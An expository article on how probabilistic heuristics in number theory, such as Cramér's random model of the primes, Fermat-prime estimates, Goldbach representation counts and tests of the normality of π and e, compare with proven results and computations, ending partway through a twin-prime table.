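# Probabilistic heuristics in mathematics: how predictions about unproven statements turned out

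## What a probabilistic heuristic is and how to judge one

A probabilistic heuristic is an argument that predicts a fixed mathematical fact by treating some of its ingredients as random. Number theorists often use such arguments to guess how many primes of a given shape exist, or whether an equation has any solutions in whole numbers. These arguments don't prove their predictions, but they usually give a number, which mathematicians can compare with the facts if a proof, a counterexample or a long computation later settles the question. An expert's remark that a conjecture is "almost certainly true" is a different kind of prediction. It may rest on a heuristic, on analogy with solved problems or on years of failed attempts at a refutation, and it is hard to tell which from the remark alone.

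A probability assigned to an unproven mathematical statement describes a person's uncertainty, since the statement is already either true or false. This degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, is called a credence. For example, nobody has computed the decimal digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. Every correct computation would give the same digit, but a credence of 0.1 in "the digit is a 7" seems right for someone who knows of no reason why π should favour any digit there. (Nobody has proved that π favours no digit in the long run, which is part of what mathematicians mean by its normality.) The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, compares this with a coin that has already landed and lies under somebody's hand. The coin is definitely either heads or tails, but one half is still the sensible credence.

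Gowers also gives an example without a random draw. He took five consecutive digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, starting at the 201st, and added the resulting five-digit number to 1,000,000. About 7% of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before looking he put the chance of getting a prime at 7%. The digits were 06441, and 1,006,441 is prime. On his reading, the 7% describes a class of equally arbitrary procedures, about 7% of which produce a prime, rather than the number itself. His procedure belongs to that class as long as nothing about it bears on primality. Taking the last five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰ would not qualify, because the result would be even and so could not be prime.

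### The parts of the argument

A probabilistic heuristic starts from a random model, which is an explicit random object, such as a random set of integers, that stands in for the real one. The prime number theorem states that near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the simplest random model of the primes, the core of what number theorists call Cramér's model, includes each N with probability 1/ln N. These probabilities are then combined, usually by multiplying them, which is valid only if the events are independent. The presumption of independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason for a relation. In *Is it plausible?*, the number theorist Barry Mazur (2012) sums up this attitude in the maxim that we know all the relevant systematic constraints and "the rest is random", which he calls somewhat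 hubristic and also perfectly natural.

Adding up the model's probabilities over all cases gives the expected count, a prediction of how many examples or exceptions exist. The first question is whether this sum converges. If the chances in successive cases are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it does, and the chances beyond a late enough point add up to as little as one likes. The chance of even one more success beyond that point is no larger than this remainder, so in the model successes stop after finitely many cases with probability 1. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit, and if the events are independent, infinitely many of them happen with probability 1.

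Aleksander Zujev, in *The Use of Heuristical Estimate in Number Theory*, applies this to Mersenne primes, the primes of the form 2^k − 1. The chance that 2^k − 1 is prime is about 1/(k ln 2). The sum of these chances over all k diverges, so the natural conjecture is that there are infinitely many Mersenne primes. For exponents up to a million, the sum is about 19 and the true number is 33, so the estimate has the right order of magnitude but is not much more accurate than that.

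Mazur estimates how many solutions A + B = C has when A, B and C are positive whole numbers raised to the fixed powers a, b and c, respectively, and C is at most X. There are about X^(1/a) candidates for A, X^(1/b) for B and X^(1/c) for C. The quantity A + B − C ranges over an interval of length roughly X, so if it lands there at random, it equals zero about once in X tries. The expected number of solutions is therefore about X^(1/a + 1/b + 1/c − 1). If this exponent of X is positive, the expected number grows with X. If it is negative, we would expect only finitely many solutions, excluding those in which A, B and C share a common factor.

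With a = b = c = n and n at least 4, the exponent is negative, which fits Fermat's Last Theorem that no two n-th powers of positive integers add up to another n-th power when n is at least 3. The heuristic is weaker than the theorem because it suggests only that there are finitely many solutions, not that there are none, and it is inconclusive at n = 3, where the exponent is zero. Zujev estimated the expected total number of solutions for exponents of 4 and up at 0.05. This fits the theorem, but Andrew Wiles had proved it long before, and Zujev rightly calls such exercises postdictions.

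Squares are more instructive because the naive calculation fails for them. Zujev estimates the number of right-angled triangles with whole-number sides and hypotenuse below R by assuming that a² + b² is as likely to be a square as a random number of similar size. The count divided by R should then settle near π/8, or 0.39. The actual ratio is 0.52 at R = 100 and 1.98 at R = 1,000,000, and it keeps climbing. The estimate fails because solutions are not independent. Every multiple of the triangle 3, 4, 5 is also a solution, including 6, 8, 10 and 9, 12, 15. This is an example of hidden structure, a real relation among the objects that the random model leaves out and that makes its prediction wrong.

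Some omissions from a random model are easy to catch, such as local obstructions. A local obstruction rules out some cases because of their remainders after division by a fixed number. For example, squares leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so no number that leaves remainder 3 is a sum of two squares, however common squares are. Anyone building a random model checks for local obstructions first and adjusts the probabilities. Mazur describes a worry that applies to every argument of this type, which is that the model may omit structure nobody has thought to check for.

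### A worked example: Fermat numbers

Pierre de Fermat studied the numbers Fₙ = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F₀ to F₄, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime. This led him to conjecture that every Fₙ is prime, according to *A new characterization of prime Fermat's numbers* (Bouzalmat and Sani, 2021). Leonhard Euler disproved the conjecture in 1732 by showing that F₅ = 4,294,967,297 is 641 × 6,700,417.

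Under the simplest random model, Fermat's claim that every Fₙ is prime would have looked very unlikely. Since ln Fₙ is very nearly 2ⁿ ln 2, the model gives Fₙ a chance of 1/(2ⁿ ln 2) of being prime, which halves each time n increases by 1. These chances sum to about 0.09 from n = 5 onwards, so one should expect no further primes. Mathematicians now know that F₅ to F₃₂ are all composite, so the sum for new Fermat primes starts at n = 33 and equals 1/(2³² ln 2), or about 3×10⁻¹⁰.

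But Fermat numbers are not typical numbers of their size. They are odd, which doubles the chance that each one is prime. More importantly, when n is at least 2, every prime divisor of Fₙ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2^(n+2). Euler proved a slightly weaker form of this, and Édouard Lucas sharpened it. For example, no prime below 2³⁵, about 34 billion, can divide F₃₃.

This restriction considerably weakens Fermat's evidence. If 257 were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than 16 that leaves remainder 1 on division by 32. No such prime exists, so 257 had to be prime. For 65,537, the only candidate factor is 193, and a single trial division rules it out. So 65,537 was the only one of Fermat's five primes that the restriction left any chance of being composite.

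In *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, Kent Boklan and Conway (2016) give a quick estimate, which they call simple but loose, of how much the restriction matters from n = 33 on. By a classical result of Franz Mertens, if a number N has no prime divisor up to B, its chance of being prime rises from 1/ln N to about 1.78 × ln B / ln N. With B = 2^(n+2), this multiplies the chance for F₃₃ by about 43. Summing the chances over all n from 33 on gives an expected number of primes of roughly 1.5×10⁻⁸, about forty times the uncorrected figure.

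Few of the larger primes have the right form to divide a Fermat number, but those few do so unusually often. A generic prime q divides a random number with chance 1/q. A prime k·2^m + 1, with k odd, seems to divide some Fermat number with chance about 1/k, which is vastly larger. *Fermat Divisors*, a page in The Prime Pages' database of large primes, gives the same order of magnitude. The evidence comes from a related problem. *Factors of generalized Fermat numbers* (Dubner and Keller, 1995) showed that such a prime divides some number of the form b^(2^n) + 1 for about 1/k of all bases b. Boklan and Conway conclude that the scarcity of eligible primes nearly cancels the higher chance that each one divides a Fermat number.

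Their own main estimate uses a different method. They count the primes in a short interval around Fₙ that leave remainder 1 on division by 2^(2n), as Fₙ does. They then divide by the number of primes in the interval that leave remainder 1 on division by 2^(n+2), which stand in for all numbers whose divisors have the required form. The ratio is 4/2ⁿ. This assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how evenly primes spread over remainders, and what they call the Uniformity Conceit, which is the principle that a statement true for almost all remainders is very probably true for any particular one, unless there is a good reason why not. Summing the ratios from n = 33 gives a bound of 1/2³⁰, just under one billionth.

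We can be more confident that the figure is small than that its exact value is right. The numerator includes a condition that the denominator lacks, and the result depends on the modulus chosen for that condition. Boklan and Conway say in a footnote that a larger modulus would give a smaller bound, but they reject it because it needs a wider interval. The loose estimate from Mertens's result is about sixteen times as large as theirs, so a careful estimate might be "around 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁸". This uncertainty doesn't affect whether we should expect another Fermat prime.

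The record since then fits the heuristic, but it is weak evidence. In 2016 Boklan and Conway listed F₃₃, F₃₄, F₃₅, F₄₀ and F₄₁ as the first cases about which nothing was known. In March 2021 the volunteer project FermatSearch recorded a 30-digit factor of F₄₀. The other four remain open, and F₃₃, the smallest, has more than 2.5 billion digits. By the 4/2ⁿ formula, F₄₀ had a chance of about 4×10⁻¹² of being prime, so finding a factor added nothing to what was known about the heuristic. Boklan and Conway had said in advance that they would not count such discoveries as significant progress.

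### Goldbach's conjecture and the absence of miracles

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. By the time Gowers wrote, computers had verified it up to 4×10¹⁸. In a 2007 article that Gowers discusses, the philosopher Alan Baker asked how much such checking raises anyone's confidence in the conjecture, and how much it should. He answered "not much" to both questions, partly because almost all whole numbers lie beyond any range a computer can cover.

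Gowers thinks this objection has force only where there is reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative. For Goldbach's conjecture he points to a different kind of evidence, tables of how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. Baker had already noted that these tables greatly raised confidence in the conjecture, because the number of ways tends to grow, so small numbers are, if anything, the most likely to fail. Gowers adds that the counts match in detail what a random model of the primes predicts. The model has to account for local obstructions. For example, if N is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then N − p is not a multiple of 3, which improves its chances of being prime. Multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers, which agrees with the tables.

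This is a much harder test than finding one representation for each N, as a rough calculation shows. An even number N splits into two parts in about N/2 ways, and the chance that both parts are prime is about 1/(ln N)², so the model's expected number of representations is about N/(2(ln N)²). At 4×10¹⁸ that is around 10¹⁵, and the chance of having none is about e raised to the power −10¹⁵. If the model is anywhere near right, each check was almost certain to succeed. Despite their apparent disagreement, Baker and Gowers both think that checking more even numbers one by one adds little, and both give the tables of representations much more weight. Gowers adds a stronger reason to be impressed by the tables, which is that they closely match the model's precise predictions when those predictions could easily have been wrong.

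He puts this in terms of Bayesian updating, following patterns of plausible inference that George Pólya set out in 1954. Suppose A implies B, and B turns out to be true. Bayes's formula then gives

P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)).

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in A. If B had a 1% chance of holding if A were false, learning B raises that credence to 0.99. If the chance was 90%, the credence rises only to 0.53. Gowers calls his version pseudo-Bayesian because mathematicians mostly use phrases such as "extremely likely" and would hesitate to replace them with numbers.

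A result from 2026 is an example of the weaker pattern. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported in September that an OpenAI model had proved a statement related to Goldbach's conjecture: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two positive integers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. Goldbach's conjecture implies this statement, which was still open. About half of all whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, so a large even N should have about N/8 suitable pairs. On heuristic grounds, the weaker statement was therefore close to certain whether or not Goldbach's conjecture holds. The proof is thus only slight evidence for the conjecture, though it may matter a lot as mathematics.

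Bayes's formula shows how to update a probability but does not supply the initial one. Gowers proposes that a judgment such as "Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true" is about the existence of reasons. He relies on a no-miracle principle, which says that an apparent miracle in mathematics happens only if it has an explanation. For Goldbach's conjecture to fail, some enormous even number would have to not be the sum of two primes, even though the primes behave randomly everywhere else. That would need an explanation, and experience suggests that such explanations are very rare. The probability is then a frequency, the share of such would-be miracles that turn out to have an explanation.

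Sometimes they do have one. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, within a million-millionth of an integer. Someone who knew no advanced number theory would have put the chance of that at about 10⁻¹². Gowers says this estimate would have been reasonable but mistaken. Someone who knew that 163 has a special role in algebraic number theory would have been more careful. So a person's credence depends on which class of miracles they put the statement in, and that changes with what they know.

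The principle also covers only natural statements. Gowers invents a rival to Goldbach's conjecture in which no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number greater than 2 is. Every computation so far agrees with it, because nobody can check numbers that large. Nobody believes it, though, because its failure would require no miracle. If the primes go on behaving as expected, 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes in a huge number of ways, and the invented conjecture is false.

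Gowers suggests counting the arbitrary constants in a statement as a rough measure of how natural it is, with fewer constants making it more natural. He admits that he has no justification for the no-miracle principle and finds its success mysterious. The principle is a generalisation from experience, and it could be less reliable in parts of mathematics where there has been less experience.

### Scoring the judgments

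Calibration is the match between stated credences and outcomes. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements they give a credence of 80% turn out true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between credence and outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. People minimise their expected score by stating their real credence, so someone whose real credence is 70% does worse on average by rounding up to 100%.

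A single outcome reveals very little about the quality of a forecast. Gowers's 7% for 1,006,441 scores a poor 0.86, although there was nothing wrong with it. In the same article he gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, at least a 90% chance of being true. On 20 November 2026 *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that mathematicians were racing to verify an AI proof of the hypothesis and that a human proof had emerged. If the hypothesis is counted as true, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and one of 60% scores 0.16, but the outcome favours the 90% forecaster by odds of only 3 to 2.

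Even a fair number of outcomes may be too few to check a forecaster's credences. If a forecaster gives each of twenty statements a credence of 90%, but such statements come true only 80% of the time, eighteen or more of the twenty will still come true about one time in five. Checking a credence like Boklan and Conway's one billionth this way is hopeless, because it would take billions of comparable predictions. But one can test the random model behind such a number on quantities it predicts in bulk, such as the tabulated numbers of Goldbach representations.

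Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on formalizing heuristic arguments, looked through the roughly 100 conjectures in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that about 80 have a probabilistic heuristic. About 30 follow directly from Cramér's model, 9 need slightly more elaborate random models of the primes, and 8 are simple counts for equations like Fermat's. Another 30 or so form a more varied group, whose size he estimated by sampling conjectures and checking how often he could find an argument within an hour. An hour was not enough for the remaining 20. He knew of no heuristic for some conjectures, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which is about the rational solutions of certain cubic equations. Christiano also noted that many people think number theory is unusually well suited to this kind of reasoning, so the proportion may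 be different in other fields.

Those were all unsolved problems, though, and the ones people manage to settle are not a random sample of them. One counterexample can refute a false claim about all whole numbers, as the factor 641 refuted Fermat's, but a true claim needs a proof, which may be hardest to find where the heuristic is most secure. Gowers credits Don Zagier with observing that many problems in number theory are hard because solving them means proving that something entirely expected happens. The claim that there are no more Fermat primes is an example, and no count of settled conjectures includes it because nobody has proved it. Such a count will therefore tend to include too many conjectures refuted by computation, and too many that are true for a special reason somebody could find.

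The sample is also skewed because mathematicians retell the cases in which a convincing pattern broke down, and seldom the thousands in which the expected thing happened. This makes heuristics look less reliable. Calculating a heuristic after the answer is known can have the opposite effect, because people can keep adjusting the model until it agrees. For example, Zujev's corrected formula for right-angled triangles fits the counts well, but he found it after seeing them.

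## The digits of π, e and other constants

A simple random model treats each decimal digit of a number as an independent draw from 0 to 9, with probability 1/10 for each value. A number is normal in base 10 if, as in this model, every block of k digits appears with long-run frequency 10⁻ᵏ, for every k. Each digit then makes up a tenth of all digits, and each pair a hundredth of all pairs. Normality in another base b is defined the same way, with b⁻ᵏ in place of 10⁻ᵏ.

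The idea comes from Émile Borel, who showed in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal in every base, meaning that a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 is normal with probability 1. Normality is therefore a sensible default assumption for a constant like π, but there are infinitely many exceptions, including every fraction, whose digits eventually repeat.

### What mathematicians have proved

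Nobody has proved that π, e, √2 or ln 2 is normal in any base. Gowers points out that nobody has even ruled out that all the decimal digits of π are 0 or 1 from some point on. *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2012) notes that nobody knows whether half of the binary digits of √2 are 0s in the long run. The bound it cites guarantees about √N ones among the first N binary digits when N is large. For a trillion digits, that formula gives a million ones, while the random model predicts 500 billion.

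In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the irrationality exponent of π is 2. The irrationality exponent of x measures how well fractions approximate x. It is the largest ν (strictly, the supremum) for which infinitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q^ν of x. Almost all real numbers have exponent 2, so π is typical in this respect (Cook 2026, *Irrationality exponent of π*).

The new theorem restricts the digits of π only weakly. Suppose that k zeros follow the n-th decimal place of π. Cutting π off at that place gives a fraction with denominator 10ⁿ and an error below 10^−(n+k). If the exponent is 2, then for large n, k cannot be much larger than n. The best earlier bound on the exponent, 7.10321, allowed k to be about six times n. The new theorem therefore still allows a run of zeros as long as everything before it, whereas the random model predicts that the longest run of zeros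 in the first trillion digits is about 12 digits long.

Another way to measure progress is to count how many different blocks of n digits occur. A normal number contains all 10ⁿ, and irrationality alone guarantees n + 1. Bugeaud and Kim (2025) showed in *On the b-ary expansion of a real number* that an irrationality exponent of 2 guarantees at least about 8n/7 blocks when n is large. This result already applied to e, and it now applies to π. It also applies to ln 2, whose exponent Liu, Jiang and Zhang determined in October 2026, according to Chudnovsky (2026) in *Irrationality exponents of logarithmic numbers*.

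Mathematicians know more about √2 because it is algebraic, meaning it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 2007, Boris Adamczewski and Yann Bugeaud proved that for irrational algebraic numbers, the number of distinct n-digit blocks grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. Bugeaud and Jan-Hendrik Evertse then showed that it exceeds n(log n)^η for infinitely many n, whenever η is below 1/11. In October, *The exponent 1/4 in three complexity bounds* (Stephan 2026) raised the limit on η to 1/4. A month later, *The Evertse–Ferretti interval result for a set of weights* (Stephan 2026) raised it to 1/2, which is as far as the method goes. Both of Stephan's proofs are machine-verified. But even for n = 10¹⁰⁰, the new bound is only about 15n, and in the October paper Stephan describes the normality of such numbers as "far out of reach".

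### Shanks and the missing 7s

Because so little has been proved, most of the evidence for normality comes from counting digits. Among N random digits, the expected count of any one value is N/10, with a standard deviation of √(N × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3√N. The chi-squared statistic combines the ten counts by squaring the difference between each digit's observed and expected counts, dividing by the expected count, and adding up the results. For random digits, the total averages 9, and it exceeds 16.9 or falls below 3.3 about 5% of the time each. A total above 16.9 would suggest that the counts are too uneven for random digits, and a total below 3.3 would suggest that they are too even.

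William Shanks published 607 decimals of π in 1853. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) reprints them and gives the count of each digit. If all ten digits are equally likely, the expected count of each is 60.7.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 58 | 64 | 67 | 67 | 64 | 56 | 62 | 44 | 59 | 66 |
| Contribution to chi-squared | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 4.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

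Augustus De Morgan remarked on the shortage of 7s in a book published in 1872, after his death. The standard deviation is 7.4, so a count of 44 is 2.3 standard deviations too low. De Morgan put the odds against such a large departure, in either direction, at 45 to 1. That is about right for a digit chosen in advance, but he singled out the 7s because they were scarce. The chance that at least one of the ten digits would be that far off is about one in five. The chi-squared statistic, which covers all ten digits, is 7.3, slightly below the average for random digits.

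In the mid-1940s D. F. Ferguson recomputed π with a different formula and found that Shanks's digits were wrong from the 528th place on. This mistake explains only part of the shortage of 7s. The 80 wrong digits contain seven 7s, about the expected number. The correct digits in those places happen to contain thirteen, so correcting the mistake adds six 7s and brings the total for the first 607 decimals to 50. Most of the shortage was in the first 527 places, which contain only 37 7s when 53 would be expected. (Shanks also made two short slips in those places, but neither involved a 7.) The shortage in π itself was an ordinary fluctuation, and it had mostly gone by the 1,000th decimal. The first 1,000 decimals contain 95 7s.

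Digit counts are also a poor check on a calculation, since Shanks's wrong digits looked about as random as the right ones.

### The digits of e on the ENIAC

In 1949 the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated more than 2,000 digits each of π and e. John von Neumann had proposed the run partly to study how the digits were distributed. In 1950 he, Nicholas Metropolis and George Reitwiesner reported nothing unusual about π, but in the first 2,000 digits of e, the counts of the digits 0 to 9 were suspiciously close to equal. Each digit would be expected about 200 times. Counts from random digits would typically differ from 200 by about 13, but the counts for e typically differed by about 5. The chi-squared statistic was about 1.1, and random digits would give a value that low less than once in a thousand tries.

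The continued fraction of e, another way of writing the number, follows a simple regular pattern, and nobody knows of a similar one for π. One could reasonably have suspected that some of this structure also appeared in e's decimal digits.

The anomaly disappears with more digits. For the first 10,000 digits of e, the statistic is 8.6, which is close to average. For the first 100,000 it is 17.7, which makes the counts slightly too uneven by the usual 5% standard. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2016), in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics*, tracked the counts up to 100 million digits. A 5% test would have rejected equal frequencies at lengths between 82,100 and 254,000 digits, but not at 100 million.

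We should expect this from random digits if someone keeps testing them. A test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm 5% of the time for any fixed number of digits. If someone keeps repeating the test as more digits arrive, it is certain to give infinitely many false alarms.

### Brouwer's undecided question

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected the assumption that every statement about an infinite object is either true or false. One of his examples was whether the string 0123456789 occurs in the decimal digits of π. Nobody could answer this in the 1920s, and Brouwer saw no guarantee that anyone ever would.

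Under the random model, however, the string should eventually appear. It begins at any given place with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so its expected count in the first N digits is about N/10¹⁰. The chance that it is absent from them is about e^(−N/10¹⁰), which tends to zero as N grows.

In 1997 Yasumasa Kanada and Daisuke Takahashi computed about 51.5 billion digits of π. If the digits behaved like random ones, there was a 99.4% chance that they would include the string 0123456789. Kanada found it starting at decimal place 17,387,594,880. The expected count up to that place is 1.74, and random digits would take at least that long to produce the string about 18% of the time, so it appeared a little late, but not surprisingly so. The string occurs six times in the computed digits, compared with an expected count of about five.

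This forecast came true, but it was not very risky, because it could have failed only if the digits of π were far from random or by bad luck under the model. The result did not affect Brouwer's philosophical point, because one can always pick a longer string. For example, the first run of a hundred 7s should begin around place 10¹⁰⁰, which no computation will reach.

### Trillions of digits

Peter Trueb counted every string of one, two or three digits in the first 22.4 trillion decimals of π and in its base-16 digits, and found all the frequencies consistent with normality (*Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, 2016). This is a sensitive test for a constant bias. If the true share of one digit were 10.00005% instead of 10%, its count would have been about eight standard deviations too high.

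The record computation at the end of 2025 reached 314 trillion decimals. Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, tested all of them. For each of the 628 files in the published dataset, they ran a chi-squared test on how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit numbers came up. If the digits behave randomly, the 628 p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they did. (A p-value is the probability, under the random model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.)

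Razeto and Rossi also used the digits to generate random points in a square. The share of points that land inside a quarter circle should be π/4. Their 22.4 trillion points gave an estimate of 3.14159313 for π. This is 1.4 standard errors too high (p = 0.17), which is also unremarkable.

However, Reinhard Ganz argued in a 2014 paper that the digits of π are not statistically random. He divided the first ten trillion digits into 222 blocks and marked each block according to how many of its nine-digit groups contained five identical digits in a row. He found that the lengths of runs of identical marks departed from randomness at the 0.1% significance level.

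Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in computational science*, reproduced Ganz's numbers exactly, then repeated the test with nine other block counts between 213 and 258. None gave a significant result. It would be strange for a real bias in the digits to appear with 222 blocks and vanish with 217 or 226. Ganz gave no reason for choosing 222, and Bailey and colleagues found his conclusion unconvincing.

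### Normality and randomness come apart

All these tests compare digits with the random model, which is not quite the same as testing normality. The difference is easiest to see in deliberately constructed numbers.

A number can be normal and still look nothing like a random one over any range we can check. An example is David Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112131415…, which lists the positive whole numbers in order. Champernowne proved in 1933 that it is normal in base 10, yet its pattern is so simple that anyone can predict the next digit. It also fails the chi-squared test by a huge margin. In the first 5,888,889 digits, which end with the number 999,999, each digit from 1 to 9 occurs exactly 600,000 times, but 0 occurs only 488,889 times because no whole number starts with 0. The statistic is about 18,900, compared with an average of 9 for random digits. The share of zeros does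 approach 10%, but very slowly.

A number can also be normal in one base and not in another. The standard example is a constant named after Richard Stoneham, the sum of 1/(3ⁿ × 2^(3ⁿ)) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, or 0.54188368…. Mathematicians have proved that it is normal in base 2 but not in base 6, as Bailey and colleagues describe in the 2016 paper.

The formula shows why the constant is not normal in base 6. The n-th term equals a whole number divided by 6^(3ⁿ), so its base-6 expansion stops at place 3ⁿ. The next term's first nonzero digit comes only at about place 1.16 × 3ⁿ, and every digit in between is 0. For example, there are 16 zeros after the 81st base-6 digit and 121 zeros after the 729th. These gaps grow in proportion to the number of digits before them. At the end of each gap, its zeros alone make up nearly 14% of all the digits so far, so the pair 00 appears too often for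 a normal number, where its frequency would be 1/36, or 2.8%.

Hidden structure like this makes a random model fail, and tests in base 2 would not reveal it. Counting digits in one base is therefore weak evidence about other bases, unless the two bases are powers of the same number, such as 2 and 16.

A number can also pass a weaker test of normality without being normal. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) describes a number, constructed with the help of GPT-5.6 Pro, whose block frequencies are all correct if each block is counted together with its rearrangements, so that 12 and 21 go into the same total. The number is not normal because some blocks are more common than their rearrangements.

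### From digit counts to a probability

In a 2012 paper, Bailey and colleagues tried to calculate something close to a credence that π is normal, using its first 15.9 trillion binary digits. They first checked that strings of up to five bits occurred with about the right frequencies. Then they looked at the runs of 0s between successive 1s, the longest of which had 42 zeros. From this they calculated that the decision "π is not normal" has a credibility of about 4 × 10⁻³⁰⁶⁴.

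That figure depends on a poor approximation. Bailey and colleagues assumed that a gap exceeds d with probability e^(−d/2), which gives the right average gap but makes long gaps far too common. The approximation predicts about 7,000 gaps longer than 42 in the data, and the probability came out tiny because there were none. For fair random bits, the probability halves with every extra 0, so only one or two gaps longer than 42 would be expected, and finding none is ordinary.

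The interpretation is also backwards. The calculation gives the probability of the observed gaps if π is normal and the gap model holds. An extremely small value would usually be evidence against those assumptions, so it can't be the probability that π is not normal. With the correct gap probabilities, the data fit the random model.

In a more careful attempt, Gronau and Wagenmakers compared two hypotheses about the first 100 million decimals of π. The first gives every digit probability 1/10. The second gives the digits some fixed set of probabilities, with all such sets equally likely in advance. The data were 1.86 × 10³⁰ times as likely under the first hypothesis. When they changed the second to favour probabilities near 1/10, the ratio was still 1.92 × 10²². Both ratios are overwhelming evidence against a constant bias in single digits, but they did not test longer blocks.

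π could also fail to be normal without having a constant bias. Imagine a number that agrees with π for the first 314 trillion places and contains no 7s after that. It isn't normal, yet it would get exactly the same result as π in every test described here. By Bayes's formula, data that are equally likely under two hypotheses leave the odds between them unchanged, so counting digits cannot lower the probability of a change that comes after the last digit counted. Anyone who thinks such a change is unlikely must have thought so before looking at the digits.

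Gowers gives a two-step argument for thinking that π is normal. First, if π is not normal, there must be a reason for the bias (the no-miracle principle again). Second, almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias very clear within the first million digits. He admits that the second step is slightly less convincing, because some natural patterns in mathematics last a surprisingly long time and then break, like the long string of 9s in e^(π√163). But for π not to be normal, a pattern would now have to start after trillions of digits, and he finds it very hard to imagine how anyone could prove that.

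The two constructed numbers fit the second step fairly well. Stoneham's constant has a run of 16 zeros within its first hundred base-6 digits, which has a chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at any given place in random digits. The patterns in Champernowne's number are visible immediately. However, both numbers were designed to have simple digit expansions, so they may not be a good guide to a constant from geometry. The argument also relies on what mathematicians can imagine, which is hard to quantify. A very high credence that π is normal seems reasonable to me only as a judgment about the possible reasons for it not to be normal, and the digit counts rule out those that would have shown up early.

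In the 1990s David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found a formula that gives base-16 digits of π without computing the earlier ones. Bailey and Richard Crandall later used formulas of this type to reduce normality to a question about a simple sequence. For π in base 16, each term comes from multiplying the previous one by 16, adding a fraction that shrinks towards zero, and dropping the whole-number part. If the terms spread evenly between 0 and 1, then π is normal in base 16. Gowers calls this question simpler-looking but still wide open, and the answer he considers probable would make π normal in base 16.

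## Prime numbers treated as a random set

The simplest random model of the primes fails immediately, unlike the corresponding model of the digits of π, which has so far passed every sound test. Number theorists have corrected the model of the primes more than once. The corrected versions give precise predictions, which can be compared with large counts and, in a few cases, with theorems.

### Cramér's model and its largest gaps

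In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér introduced the random set described earlier, which contains each n above 2 with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. The set is a very good model for counting primes over long ranges. With probability 1, the number of its members up to x differs from the integral of 1/ln t by little more than √x. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) notes that the same statement about the actual primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

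The model also predicts the largest gaps. Near x, the chance that k numbers in a row all stay out of the set is (1 − 1/ln x)^k, or about e^(−k/ln x). The set has about x/ln x members up to x, and a gap could start at any of them, so the expected count of gaps longer than k is

(x/ln x) × e^(−k/ln x).

In the random set, the expected number of gaps up to x that are longer than c(ln x)² is about x^(1−c)/ln x. This grows without limit when c is below 1 and shrinks to zero when c is 1 or more, so the largest gap up to x should be about (ln x)². Cramér proved a statement of this kind for the random set and suggested that it also holds for the primes.

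Setting the expected count equal to 1 gives a slightly finer estimate, ln x × (ln x − ln ln x). Banks and colleagues credit it to Cadwell and say that tables of gaps strongly support it. For example, a gap of 1,132 follows the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, where the finer estimate is 1,105.

The random model ignores divisibility by 2. It treats an even number as about as likely to be prime as its odd neighbours, so it predicts about x/(ln x)² pairs of consecutive whole numbers up to x that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in every pair is even and 2 is the only even prime. This constraint is called a local obstruction, and every other small prime creates a similar one.

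### Correcting for small divisors

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had worked out the correction in 1923, before Cramér proposed his model. Take twin primes, which are pairs of primes n and n + 2. Cramér's model treats the two numbers as independent, so for each prime p it gives a chance of (1 − 1/p)² that p divides neither. The true proportion is different. For p = 2, both numbers are odd half the time, whereas independence would give a quarter, so the estimate needs a factor of 2. For an odd prime p, n must avoid two of the p possible remainders, and the proportion is 1 − 2/p. The factor is then

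(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

The correction factor is 2 for p = 2, 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and quickly approaches 1 for larger primes. Multiplying the factors for all primes gives 1.32032…, which is twice the number usually called the twin prime constant. The predicted number of twin prime pairs up to x is 1.32032… times the integral of 1/(ln t)² from 2 to x.

| | Twin prime pairs below 10¹⁸ |
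|---|---|
| Cramér's model, uncorrected | about 612,483,092,800,000 |
| With Hardy and Littlewood's factor | about 808,675,901,500,000 |
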